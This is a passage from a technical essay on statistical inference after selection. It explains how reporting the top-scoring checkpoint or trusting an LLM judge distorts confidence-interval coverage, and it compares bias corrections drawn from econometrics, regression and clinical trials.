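
The selected curse always equals the global curse plus regret. The team's draw was unlucky. Over many repetitions, the selected curse averages about 0.5 points, the global curse 0.1 and regret 0.4. The procedure's average accuracy is the best candidate's accuracy minus average regret, which again gives 61.6%.

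For two candidates, the average regret is

E[regret] = gap × Φ( −gap / SE of the difference )

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, so the second factor is the chance of picking the worse candidate. The formula doesn't depend on the score the team publishes, so correcting that score downward after the choice leaves regret unchanged. Choosing with fewer items increases regret. If the team used half of its items to choose and kept the other half for reporting, the reported score would be free of selection bias, but average regret in the example would rise from 0.4 to 0.7 points.

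Berman and colleagues found no method that was best for every goal. When the true differences between versions in their simulations were small, cross-fitting estimated the selected version's performance with the least bias. Cross-fitting involves selecting a version on one half of the data, measuring its performance on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. A bootstrap correction had less bias when estimating the best version's performance, while selecting on all the data minimized regret. When the differences were large, the uncorrected estimate did well on every goal. Berman and colleagues also propose an adaptive correction for intervals.

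Their recommendation that a company with a good default version focus on the global curse when testing challengers is open to question, because a company that switches gets the performance of the version it selected. With the 60% baseline above, an estimate of the best candidate's gain would suggest a 2-point improvement, but the company would lose 2 points by switching. The selected version's gain seems the better target whenever a company is deciding whether to adopt that version.

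### Fixed and moving targets

The Hausman pretest is used to choose between two estimators of the same target. In the checkpoint case, the estimator is always the average score, but the target is 62% if A wins and 58% if B wins. This difference matters because a data-driven choice can harm an interval in two ways. The chosen estimator may be biased for the target even without selection, as the random effects estimator can be, and luck may have influenced the choice. A checkpoint's score is an unbiased estimate of that checkpoint's own accuracy, so only luck in the choice biases it.

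The Hausman example from Kabaila and colleagues shows how much of the lost coverage comes from bias in the random effects estimator. At a true gap of 2, only 754 of 1,000 two-stage intervals contained β. If the target instead depends on which estimator the pretest selects, a random effects interval only has to contain the average value of the random effects estimator. By that standard, 951 of the same 1,000 intervals succeed, because the count now includes those that missed β only because of the bias. This higher coverage doesn't justify using the pretest, however, because the economist wanted the slope β, and the random effects estimator's average value is a different quantity.

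Berk, Brown and colleagues introduced moving targets to the study of regression in *Valid post-selection inference* (2013). They start from the fact that a coefficient's meaning depends on which other variables are in the model. For example, younger people might be less likely than older people to buy a new gadget, yet more likely to buy it than older people with the same income. The coefficient on age then has opposite signs with and without income in the model, and each is the answer to a legitimate question. With 10 variables, the possible models can contain as many as 5,120 different coefficients. Berk and colleagues propose that an analyst who selects a model should treat that model's coefficients as the targets. They contrast this with the view that only the full model's coefficients are real targets, because the full model describes how the data came about.

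The two views can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. *TwinPoSI* (Wang, Li and Li, 2026) gives an example with 1,500 observations and 303 variables, one of which has a coefficient of +1 in the full model. The LASSO, a method that fits a regression and drops variables that contribute little, kept 45 variables and dropped 61 that had weak but real effects. In the selected model, that variable's coefficient was about −0.6 because it had absorbed the effects of the dropped variables. An interval entirely below zero could therefore be correct for the selected model but wrong about the sign in the full model.

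### How naive intervals perform with a moving target

Leeb and colleagues tested how much the choice of target matters by checking the same intervals against both targets. In their simplest case, a regression has two explanatory variables and the analyst wants the coefficient of the first. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard rule for choosing models, keeps the second variable only if its estimated coefficient is more than √2 standard errors from zero. The analyst then reports a naive 95% interval from the selected model.

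When the two estimated coefficients had a correlation of 0.9, the minimum coverage was about 91% for the selected model's own coefficient and about 56% for the coefficient in the full model. Coverage falls for the same reason as it does after the Hausman pretest. Suppose the second variable's true coefficient is one standard error from zero. AIC then drops the variable about 65% of the time, which shifts the estimate of the first coefficient by about two of the smaller model's standard errors. The smaller model's interval contains the full-model coefficient only 46% of the time. The wider intervals that Berk and colleagues propose raised the minimum coverage to 96% for the selected model's coefficient but only to 62% for the full-model coefficient, which they were not designed to cover.

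Leeb and colleagues then simulated regressions with 30 observations and 10 variables, using three sets of values for the variables. They compared AIC with the LASSO and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which tends to choose smaller models than AIC. The table gives the range of minimum coverage across the three sets.

| Selection rule | Naive interval, moving target | Naive interval, fixed target |
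|---|---|---|
| AIC | 81% to 92% | 54% to 82% |
| BIC | 84% to 89% | 26% to 51% |
| LASSO | 93% to 95% | 1% to 10% |

The LASSO has both the best and the worst results. In the cases with the lowest coverage, it nearly always chose the model that contained only the variable of interest. Because this choice hardly varied, it did little harm to intervals for that model's own coefficient, but the model's estimate was badly biased for the full-model coefficient.

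The search for these minimums also had a selection problem. Leeb and colleagues first estimated coverage for 10,000 sets of true coefficients, using 100 simulated samples for each, and the lowest of that many noisy estimates is likely to be too low. They therefore retested the worst 1,000 sets with 1,000 samples each, then ran 500,000 new samples for the worst of those. A more thorough search could still find lower coverage.

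Part of this result carries over to benchmark scores. Before selection, a checkpoint's score, like a coefficient in a selected model, is an unbiased estimate of its own target, so the bias behind the results in the fixed-target column is absent. The moving target is also easier to defend for checkpoints. At least one of the three authors considers it debatable in regression, because the coefficient's meaning depends on the data and the selection rule. Accuracy means the same thing for every checkpoint, and the selected checkpoint is the one people will use.

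The mild loss of coverage after selection by AIC, BIC or the LASSO does not carry over so easily to checkpoint selection. Those methods choose a model by its overall fit to the data, which involves the reported coefficient only indirectly, whereas developers who release the top-scoring checkpoint choose it by the same score they announce. Berk and colleagues showed that the regression counterpart, choosing the model in which the coefficient of interest looks most significant, needs wider intervals than any other selection rule. Leeb and colleagues left such rules out of their comparison because they are hard to justify statistically.

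The match isn't exact, since the regression rule favors large errors in either direction and the checkpoint rule favors only upward ones. But picking the highest score is a sensible way to find a good checkpoint, so evaluators can't dismiss the rule as one nobody should use. The 81% to 95% in the moving-target column therefore doesn't show how low coverage can fall for a top-scoring checkpoint, which depends on how many candidates there were and how close they were in true accuracy.

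## Choosing between two ways of measuring the same score

Releasing a different checkpoint changes the accuracy that the interval should cover. Evaluators also use data to choose between ways of measuring the same target, as researchers do with the Hausman pretest. The main example comes from grading.

Evaluators can't use an answer key to grade essays, summaries or advice. Human graders are slow and expensive, so a second language model, called a judge, often does the grading. Evaluators want to estimate the share of the tested model's answers that people would accept. They typically have human grades for a small sample of answers and the judge's grades for a much larger one. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the human sample alone gives a noisy estimate and the judge's grades alone give a biased one. The human estimate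 corresponds to fixed effects in the Hausman setting, and the judge's estimate to random effects.

### How a judge's errors turn into bias

A judge's sensitivity is the probability that it accepts an answer that people accept. Its specificity is the probability that it rejects an answer that people reject. If θ is the true accuracy, then

bias = (1 − specificity)(1 − θ) − (1 − sensitivity) θ

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%. The judge wrongly accepts 15% of the bad answers, which adds 6 points to the score, and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones, which subtracts 3. The measured score is therefore 63% on average.

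This judge agrees with people on 91% of answers, but that rate doesn't show whether its errors cancel. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that 91% agreement is compatible with a bias of up to 9 points in either direction.

Grading more answers with the judge narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the bias. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, grading 1,000 answers. For most of the 21 true accuracies they tried, naive intervals around the judge's scores almost never contained the true value. The exceptions were close to 75%, where this judge's two kinds of error cancel.

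### A pretest between people and the judge

Suppose that people grade 267 of the model's answers and the judge with the 3-point bias grades 2,331 others. The human estimate has a standard error of 3 points and the judge's has a standard error of 1. The two are independent because they concern different answers. The team reports the judge's estimate with its naive 95% interval unless a 5% test finds that the two estimates disagree, in which case it reports the human one. The coverage follows in five steps:

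1. The difference between the estimates has a standard error of √(3² + 1²), or 3.16 points. The test therefore rejects only if they differ by more than 1.96 × 3.16, or 6.2 points.
2. The true difference is 3 points, or 0.95 standard errors. The test passes with probability Φ(1.96 − 0.95) − Φ(−1.96 − 0.95), so the team uses the judge 84% of the time.
3. The judge's interval extends 1.96 points to each side, so it contains the true accuracy only if chance lowers the judge's score by between 1.04 and 4.96 points. That happens 14.9% of the time. The test passes in 94% of those cases, which leaves 14.0%.
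4. The test rejects 15.8% of the time. In 2.7 of those 15.8 percentage points, the human estimate is so far off that its interval misses too, which leaves 13.1%.
5. Total coverage is 14.0% + 13.1%, or about 27%.

Coverage is much lower than the 75% in the main Hausman example because the judge's bias is three times its own standard error but slightly less than one standard error of the difference, so the test usually misses it. The same calculation for other biases gives:

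| Judge's bias, in points | Judge's coverage if always used | Chance that the team uses the judge | Coverage after the pretest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| 1 | 83% | 94% | 82% |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 52% |
| 3 | 15% | 84% | 27% |
| 4 | 2% | 76% | 24% |
| 6 | 0% | 52% | 45% |
| 9 | 0% | 19% | 79% |
| 12 | 0% | 3% | 94% |

Coverage of the interval after the pretest is lowest, about 23%, when the judge's bias is 3.6 points. A human-only interval with 23% coverage would extend 0.9 points to each side, whereas the interval after the pretest extends 2.2 points on average even if the judge has no bias.

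A better test would have the judge also grade the 267 human-graded answers and compare the two grades answer by answer. The standard error of the difference falls from 3.16 to 1.83 points, for the same reason that pairing narrows the interval for a gain. The test detects the 3-point bias 38% of the time instead of 16%, and the interval's coverage rises to 45%, which is still less than half its nominal level.

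### Tests that approve a judge

Researchers have proposed several formal tests for this decision, and the best developed is the alt-test, from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025). It is designed for 50 to 100 items graded by at least three people. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge matches the remaining people at least as well as that person does, with an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people by a statistically significant margin. Calderon and colleagues say researchers can then "confidently rely" on its grades. On nine of their ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to data in which different people grade different items, and finds that about 100 items are often enough.

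These tests have a safer default than a Hausman pretest. Researchers who use a Hausman pretest keep the convenient estimator unless the data show a problem, so a small sample makes them more likely to keep it. With the alt-test, they keep the human graders unless the data favor the judge.

But the alt-test measures how well the judge matches individual people, while an interval for accuracy depends on the judge's average error. The judge in the example agrees with the consensus on 91% of answers and overstates accuracy by 3 points, whereas a person with the same agreement rate who errs equally often in both directions has no bias. The alt-test could justify using that judge to label a dataset, where a typical person's error rate may be acceptable, but a naive interval around the judge's average would have only 15% coverage.

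### Correcting the bias instead of testing for it

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed a method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) that uses the human grades to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. The judge has to grade the human-graded answers too. With n answers graded both ways and N graded only by the judge, the estimator is

θ_PP = (judge's average on the N answers) + (average of human grade minus judge's grade on the n answers)

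The second term estimates the bias with its sign reversed, so the sum is unbiased however poor the judge is. Its variance, with s for the human grade and j for the judge's, is

Var(θ_PP) = Var(j) / N + Var(s − j) / n

The human average has variance Var(s)/n. When N is large, the corrected interval is therefore narrower if the variance of the difference between the two grades is less than Var(s). If the two kinds of grade have about the same variance, this requires their correlation to exceed about 0.5. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were only 70%, the correction would raise the standard error in the example from 3 points to 3.5 and so widen the interval.

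A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

θ_λ = (human average) + λ × (judge's average on the N answers − judge's average on the n answers)

At λ = 0 this is the human average and at λ = 1 it is the original estimator. With the best weight, the variance is

Var(s)/n × [ 1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N) ]

where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge's grades. This is never larger than the variance of the human average. For the 70% judge, it gives a standard error of 2.8 points.

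Teams have to estimate the best weight from the same data, but this does little harm in large samples because the estimator is unbiased at every fixed weight. A slightly wrong weight makes the estimate less precise without introducing the judge's bias, all of which would enter the estimate after a wrong choice based on a pretest.

The table compares the options for the judge with the 3-point bias. It includes the Rogan–Gladen estimator, an older correction for imperfect medical tests, which Lee and colleagues recommend for judges. It estimates sensitivity and specificity from the human-graded answers and solves for the true accuracy:

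θ_RG = (judge's average + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

| Method | Average distance from center to end of interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades only | 5.9 points | 95% |
| Judge only | 2.0 points | 15% |
| Judge unless a 5% test rejects | 2.6 points | 27% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.9 points | about 95% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.1 points | about 95% |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 3.8 points | about 95% |

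With 267 human grades, PPI++ is as precise here as about 650 human grades alone would be. A gain this large is unlikely for the newest models. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly, no unbiased method can improve precision more than doubling the number of human grades would. In the example, the judge's agreement is 91% and the model's accuracy is 60%, so the limit does not apply. In their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, right-or-wrong grades from the judge cut the number of human grades needed by more than half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, instead gave the probability that each answer was right, the reduction was also slightly more than half for Llama 3 70B.

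### When each correction is valid

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the human-graded answers are a random sample of all the answers. If a team reuses grades from an easier set of questions, the bias estimate may not apply. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it remains valid when the share of good answers changes, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity do not. When they tested it on win rates from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, its 95% intervals had coverage of 95% to 99% for six models. But the intervals were wide, and for all seven judges examined on that benchmark, the human grades alone would have given a smaller variance.

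Chen and colleagues proved that when human grades come from a random sample of the answers, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also proved that, in this setting, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be for right-or-wrong grades.

With Rogan–Gladen, teams may also be tempted to measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and apply them to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures judge quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using a shared correction in biology produced a confidently negative estimate of a difference that was positive. In Fiedler's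 simulations, PPI++ with separate human grades for each model stayed close to 95% coverage.

Fiedler suggests checking whether the judge's quality differs between the models before sharing a correction. This check is itself a pretest. On math questions, the same judge's estimated difference was −0.12, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.02. The interval includes zero, so a team could pass the check with a difference as large as 0.25. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction, and advises reporting each model's judge quality with its uncertainty. A team that has the budget for human grades for every model doesn't need to share a correction.

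### Estimating a full benchmark from a few items

A team that wants to run the model on fewer items faces a similar choice. It can estimate the model's accuracy on the full benchmark with the unbiased but noisy average on a small random sample of the items, or it can predict the full score from the sample using the complete results of older models. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, found that 100 curated items were enough for an accurate estimate on MMLU, which has about 14,000. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) tests predictions from as few as one or eight questions per task.

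In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. The table gives the average error, in points, for three of the methods with 50 items per model.

| Method | New models similar to the older ones | New models all better than the older ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on older models' results | 2.9 | 13.6 |
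| Regression with a correction like PPI++ | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression is the most accurate of the three for familiar kinds of model but by far the least accurate for better models, which are usually the ones people want to evaluate. With 200 items, its error for better models was still 11.1 points, while the random sample's error fell to 2.0.

A team might plan to trust the prediction unless it differs too much from the sample average. For a model that scores 80%, an interval based on 50 random items extends about 11 points to each side, so a prediction that is 10 points off could easily fall inside it. The corrected method needs no such test and beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks when the new models were better. Its advantage was modest, and doubling the random sample did better on average.

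### Test-then-pool in clinical trials

Medical statisticians face the same problem when a trial has few control patients (those who receive the standard treatment) but hospital records or earlier trials contain many more. Adding the outside patients would make the comparison more precise, but they may differ from those in the trial. Under a rule called test-then-pool, the analyst tests whether average outcomes differ between the two groups of controls and combines them unless the test finds a significant difference. *Leveraging external data in the analysis of randomized controlled trials* (2024) runs the test at the 20% level and notes that the analysis after pooling does not account for the use of a test to decide whether to pool.

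Suppose the estimates of the controls' average outcome have the same standard errors and bias as the human and judge's estimates above, and the analyst pools them by giving the more precise one more weight, as the random effects estimator does. Coverage is then 29% with a 5% test and 46% with a 20% test. Zhu, Izem and colleagues (2026), in *Externally Controlled Trials*, warn that small trials may lack the power to detect bias in the outside data, and that a rejection discards all of those data, even if the difference is slight. *Experiment-selector cross-validated targeted maximum likelihood estimator for hybrid RCT-external data studies* (2022) calls the rule a "high-risk, high-reward strategy", because a weak test also lets in unbiased data that a stricter rule might exclude.

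Some statisticians reverse the burden of proof, as the alt-test does, and pool only if a test shows that the difference is small. *On the two-step hybrid design for augmenting randomized trials using real-world data* (2025) finds that this version can still reject true hypotheses too often. Zhu and colleagues cite a proof that replacing the yes-or-no decision with a weighted average that adapts to the data can give good point estimates but generally cannot give shorter valid intervals without further assumptions.

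Prediction-powered inference can shorten the interval because people and the judge grade some of the same answers. If they graded entirely separate answers, the only estimate of the judge's bias would be its average minus the human average, and subtracting that from the judge's average would return the human average. Trial analysts have the same problem because no patient belongs to both groups of controls. They can instead use the outside patients to build a formula that predicts outcomes, then apply it to the trial patients to explain some of the variation among them. Zhu and colleagues note that this preserves coverage even if the formula is wrong, though the gain in precision may be small.

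## Reporting the best of several checkpoints: the effect on coverage

A confidence interval can lose most of its coverage when a team that trusts an automatic judge chooses between just two estimates, because one of them is biased. Choosing between two checkpoints reduces coverage much less, because the choice can bias the interval only by favoring a checkpoint that scored well by chance. The loss of coverage depends on the number of checkpoints, how close they are in true accuracy and how strongly their scores are correlated.

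### Two checkpoints keep 95% coverage on average

If two checkpoints' scores have jointly normal errors and equal standard errors, the naive 95% interval around the higher score contains that checkpoint's true accuracy exactly 95% of the time, regardless of the true gap between the checkpoints or the correlation between their scores. Klausch, van de Ven and colleagues (2018) proved this result for two candidates in *Estimating Bayesian Optimal Treatment Regimes for Dichotomous Outcomes using Observational Data*, while studying how doctors should choose between two cancer treatments.

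A short proof uses two symmetries of the errors. Let e_A and e_B be the errors of the two scores, measured in standard errors, and let δ be A's true lead in the same units. The errors are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the labels A and B leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and an error of a given size is equally likely in either direction. B has the higher score when e_B − e_A is greater than δ.

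1. Swap the two errors and reverse both signs, so that (e_A, e_B) becomes (−e_B, −e_A). By the two symmetries, the new pair is exactly as likely as the old one.
2. The difference e_B − e_A stays the same, because (−e_A) − (−e_B) = e_B − e_A. The same checkpoint therefore wins.
3. B's error now has the size that A's error had. The probability that B wins and B's interval misses must therefore equal the probability that B wins and A's interval would have missed.
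4. The published interval misses when A wins and A's interval misses, or when B wins and B's interval misses. Step 3 lets us replace the second probability with the probability that B wins and A's interval would have missed. The sum is the probability that A's interval misses, whoever wins, which is 5%.

In the earlier example with A at 62% and B at 58%, 33 of A's published intervals and 17 of B's missed over 1,000 repetitions. If the team had always published A, 50 intervals would have missed. Publishing B whenever it won removed 17 of A's misses and added 17 of B's.

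However, the intervals that miss are usually too high. In that example, about 42 of the 50 misses lay entirely above the winner's true accuracy. If two checkpoints are equally accurate and their scores are independent, the winner's interval is too high when at least one score's error exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which has probability 1 − 0.975², or 4.9%. It is too low only when both errors are below −1.96 standard errors, which has probability 0.025², or 0.06%. For a checkpoint fixed in advance, each probability is 2.5%. A customer who treats the lower end of the interval as a safe minimum therefore faces about twice the expected risk that the true accuracy is below it, even though the interval's coverage is 95%.

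Klausch and colleagues show that if the standard errors differ, coverage lies between 92.5% and 95% when the truly worse candidate has the larger standard error, and between 95% and 97.5% when the better one does. Above 50% accuracy, the worse checkpoint usually has the larger standard error, but for A and B both standard errors round to 2.2 points, so the loss of coverage is negligible. Even if the errors have some other distribution, coverage is at least 90% as long as each interval would have 95% coverage without selection, because the published interval can miss only when at least one of the two misses, which happens at most 10% of the time.

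### Three or more checkpoints

With two tied checkpoints, selecting the one with the higher score nearly doubles the risk that the interval is too high and removes nearly all the risk that it is too low. These changes cancel, so coverage stays the same. A third tied checkpoint further increases the risk that the interval is too high. Coverage then drops, because the risk that it is too low is already near zero and can't fall enough to offset the increase.

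When K checkpoints have the same true accuracy, the winner is simply the one with the largest error. Its interval contains the true accuracy if that largest error lies between −1.96 and 1.96. For independent scores, all K errors are below 1.96 with probability 0.975^K, and all are below −1.96 with probability 0.025^K, so

coverage = 0.975^K − 0.025^K

For three checkpoints, the coverage is 92.7%. In *Confidence intervals for the means of the selected populations*, Fuentes, Casella and Wells (2018) give the general formula and prove that, when the scores are independent and equally precise, an ordinary symmetric interval has its lowest coverage when all the candidates are tied.

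Checkpoints from one training run normally face the same items, so their scores rise and fall together. Suppose every pair of scores has the same correlation r. Each error then consists of a shared part u, such as the luck of an easy set of items, and a part that belongs to that checkpoint alone. For any given u, the separate parts are independent and the previous formula applies with shifted limits. Averaging over u gives a single integral:

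coverage = ∫ φ(u) [ Φ((1.96 − √r u) / √(1 − r))^K − Φ((−1.96 − √r u) / √(1 − r))^K ] du

Here φ is the standard normal density. On average, the highest score overstates the true accuracy by SE × √(1 − r) × m_K, where m_K is the expected value of the largest of K independent standard normal errors.

| Tied checkpoints (K) | m_K | Coverage, r = 0 | Coverage, r = 0.5 | Coverage, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
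| 2 | 0.56 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 88% | 91% | 93% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 78% | 86% | 91% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 60% | 79% | 89% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 28% | 68% | 85% |

Correlation reduces the loss of coverage because the shared part of the error affects every checkpoint equally and so doesn't change which one is selected. At r = 0.8, coverage would still be about 71% even with 1,000 tied checkpoints. Using a single value of r is a simplification, since neighboring checkpoints in a real training run are probably more alike than distant ones.

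### When one candidate is clearly better

Coverage is worst when the candidates are equally good, and it mostly recovers when one is clearly better than the rest. With ten independent candidates, coverage is 78% if all are equally good, about 85% if one is truly better than the other nine by two standard errors, and about 95% if it is better by four. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, plot this recovery for 2, 10 and 50 candidates. Berman and colleagues found the largest bias in small samples and near-ties, and concluded that a correction is typically unnecessary when the leader is well ahead. The number of close competitors matters more than the total number of candidates, and the correction that Zrnic and Fithian (2024) propose in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* takes this into account. Adding forty early checkpoints that had barely learned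 the task would have almost no effect on coverage, because they have no realistic chance of being selected.

JOBSTART, a 1980s trial of job-training programs for high-school dropouts at 13 US sites, illustrates this with real estimates. Only the San Jose program had a large and statistically significant effect, raising earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. A later study tried to replicate the program at 12 other sites and estimated that it lowered earnings by $1,135. In a later version of *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) ran simulations based on the JOBSTART estimates. The winning site's estimate was too high about 85% of the time, and the naive 95% interval had coverage of only about 80%. Coverage would be 72% if all 13 sites had equal true effects and equal standard errors.

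In San Jose's case, however, Andrews and colleagues found that correcting the original estimate for selection changed it little, and they concluded that the winner's curse alone could not explain the difference between the two studies. A selection rule can have poor coverage on average even when a particular winner is far enough ahead to need little correction.

### Ten checkpoints on 500 items

Suppose a team saves ten checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and tests them all on the same 500 items. Each score has a standard error of 2.19 points, and each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.8. The team publishes the highest score.

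On average, the winning score overstates the true accuracy by 2.19 × √0.2 × 1.54, or 1.5 points. A typical announcement would therefore report 61.5%, plus or minus 4.3 points. Because the interval is wide compared with the overstatement, it still covers the true accuracy 91% of the time.

Now suppose the team reports the winner's gain over an older model that was not a candidate. This baseline also has a true accuracy of 60% and a correlation of 0.8 with each checkpoint. The paired standard error of the gain is 2.19 × √(2 × 0.2), or 1.39 points, so the interval extends 2.7 points to each side instead of 4.3. The average overstatement is still 1.5 points, because subtracting the baseline's unbiased score doesn't remove the upward bias in the winner's score. With the same bias and a narrower interval, coverage falls to 86%.

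Pairing removes the noise that the winner shares with the baseline but leaves the effect of selection untouched. The overstatement is about 0.7 standard errors for the score and 1.1 for the gain. To find the coverage from the earlier table, we need the correlation between the gains of two checkpoints over the same baseline. If b is the correlation between the baseline's score and each checkpoint's, it is

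r_gain = (1 + r − 2b) / (2(1 − b))

With r and b both at 0.8, this gives 0.5. The next table changes only the baseline.

| Baseline's correlation with each checkpoint | Interval extends on each side | Average overstatement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 points | 1.5 points | 91% |
| 0.8 | 2.7 points | 1.5 points | 86% |
| 0.9 | 1.9 points | 1.5 points | 78% |

As the baseline becomes more similar to the checkpoints, the paired comparison appears more precise and its coverage falls. A team using paired intervals therefore has more need to deal with selection. Pairing is still reasonable, because an unpaired interval contains the same overstatement and only makes it harder to see by adding noise.

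Nearly all the intervals that miss the true gain lie above it. The true gain in this example is zero, so an interval entirely above zero wrongly indicates an improvement. This happens 2.5% of the time for a checkpoint fixed in advance, but 14% of the time for the best of ten.

The naive interval for the selected checkpoint has lower coverage than the one for a checkpoint fixed in advance, but it is no shorter. For a fixed checkpoint, an interval with 86% coverage extends only 1.46 standard errors on each side. The selected checkpoint's interval extends 1.96, which makes it 34% longer for the same coverage.

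A team with items to spare can easily measure the overstatement. Chang and colleagues choose a checkpoint using half of their items, then compare its apparent gain on that half with its gain on the other half.

### Reporting a checkpoint only if it beats the last one

Many teams have a default checkpoint, such as the final one of the run. Suppose a team compares one earlier checkpoint with the final one and announces the gain only if the earlier one scores higher.

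The guarantee for two checkpoints averages over both possible winners, so it no longer helps when an interval is reported only if the newcomer wins. Hoff and Tokdar (2025), in *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, call the newcomer in such a comparison an underdog. Because there are no other selections to average over, conditional coverage is the relevant measure.

Let d be the true gain and D the observed gain, both measured in standard errors of the difference. The team reports only if D is above zero, so

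conditional coverage = P(D > 0 and D is within 1.96 of d) / P(D > 0)

| True gain over the final checkpoint, in standard errors | Chance that the team reports it | Coverage of the reported interval |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 84% | 97% |
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 92% |
| −1 | 16% | 84% |
| −1.5 | 7% | 63% |
| −1.96 | 2.5% | 0% |

Coverage is exactly nominal when the checkpoints are equally good and falls quickly as the earlier checkpoint gets worse. If the observed gain has to be positive, coverage reaches zero at a true loss of 1.96 standard errors, because the interval extends only that far below the observed gain.

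The low coverage figures apply to cases where teams rarely announce a gain. If 1,000 teams each test a checkpoint that is truly one standard error worse than the final one, 159 will announce a gain, and 25 of their intervals will miss the true difference. If the two checkpoints are truly tied, 500 teams will announce a gain, and 25 of their intervals will miss. Outsiders see only the announced intervals, so 16% of the intervals they see are wrong in the first case and 5% in the second.

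The reported gain can mislead even when the confidence interval contains the true difference. In the 500-item example, one standard error of the difference is 1.39 points, and checkpoints that are truly worse by that amount have an average reported gain of +0.7 points. Most of their intervals contain the true loss, but a reader who looks only at the reported gain gets the sign wrong.

A stricter rule makes coverage worse, although it produces fewer false announcements. If a team announces a gain only when the whole interval lies above zero, the announced intervals have 85% coverage at a true gain of one standard error and zero coverage at a true tie, because they all exclude zero.

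### How this differs from the Hausman pretest

A formula that Leeb and colleagues derived for choosing between two regressions separates the effect of luck in the choice from the effect of a biased estimator. Written for a 95% interval with known variances, it is

coverage of the fixed target = coverage of the moving target − P(biased estimator chosen) × (0.95 − biased estimator's coverage)

The effect of luck is in the first term on the right, and the effect of bias is in the subtracted term. For the main Hausman example at a true gap of 2, the formula gives 95.1% − 48.4% × (95% − 54.3%), or 75.4%, so bias accounts for the entire loss of coverage. For checkpoints the subtracted term is zero, so any loss has to come from the first term.

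| | Hausman pretest | Highest-scoring checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the lost coverage | Bias in the more precise estimator | Luck that helped the winner |
| Minimum coverage with two candidates | About 75% in the main example, and zero in the worst case | Exactly 95% |
| Where coverage is lowest | At violations large enough to matter but small enough for the test to miss | At exact ties |
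| Effect of more candidates | The usual test has only two | Coverage keeps falling if they are close competitors |

A small true difference affects coverage differently in the two cases. When exogeneity holds, both estimators in the Hausman pretest are valid, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. Selecting the best checkpoint distorts coverage most when the checkpoints are tied, because chance alone then determines which one is selected. A large difference is harmless in both cases because it makes the choice predictable. The Hausman test almost always rejects the biased estimator, and the best checkpoint almost always scores highest.

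An economist can avoid the problem by always using fixed effects, though the interval will be longer. A developer can't avoid it so easily, because refusing to select would mean giving up better checkpoints. If average coverage is enough, a developer with only two checkpoints has little reason to adjust a two-sided interval. Judging the danger by the Hausman pretest would lead the developer to overestimate it in that case and to underestimate it when choosing among dozens of independent candidates.

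### Why a larger benchmark does not restore coverage at near-ties

A larger benchmark makes every score more precise, which reduces both the average overstatement from selecting the highest score and the width of the interval. When the checkpoints are tied, using four times as many items halves both, so the coverage is unchanged.

The next table returns to the paired gain of the best of ten checkpoints, with all correlations at 0.8. It compares an exact tie with a case in which one checkpoint is truly one point better than the other nine.

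| Items | Interval extends on each side | All tied: average overstatement | All tied: coverage | One leads by a point: average overstatement | One leads by a point: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.7 points | 1.5 points | 86% | 1.4 points | 87% |
| 2,000 | 1.4 points | 0.8 points | 86% | 0.4 points | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 0.3 points | 86% | less than 0.1 points | 95% |

For any fixed lead, coverage returns to 95% as the number of items grows, because the standard error shrinks relative to the lead. With 500 items, chance often overturns a one-point lead, but with 10,000 items the best checkpoint nearly always scores highest. A smaller lead can still reduce coverage with 10,000 items, where a lead of 0.22 points gives the same 87% coverage as a one-point lead with 500.

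The Hausman pretest's lowest coverage also persists as the sample grows, but it occurs at ever smaller correlations. In both cases, the troublesome differences shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. Andrews and colleagues use differences of this size to describe large samples in which the best option remains uncertain. In the later version of their paper, they warn that methods that ignore the winner's curse can be unreliable even in large samples.

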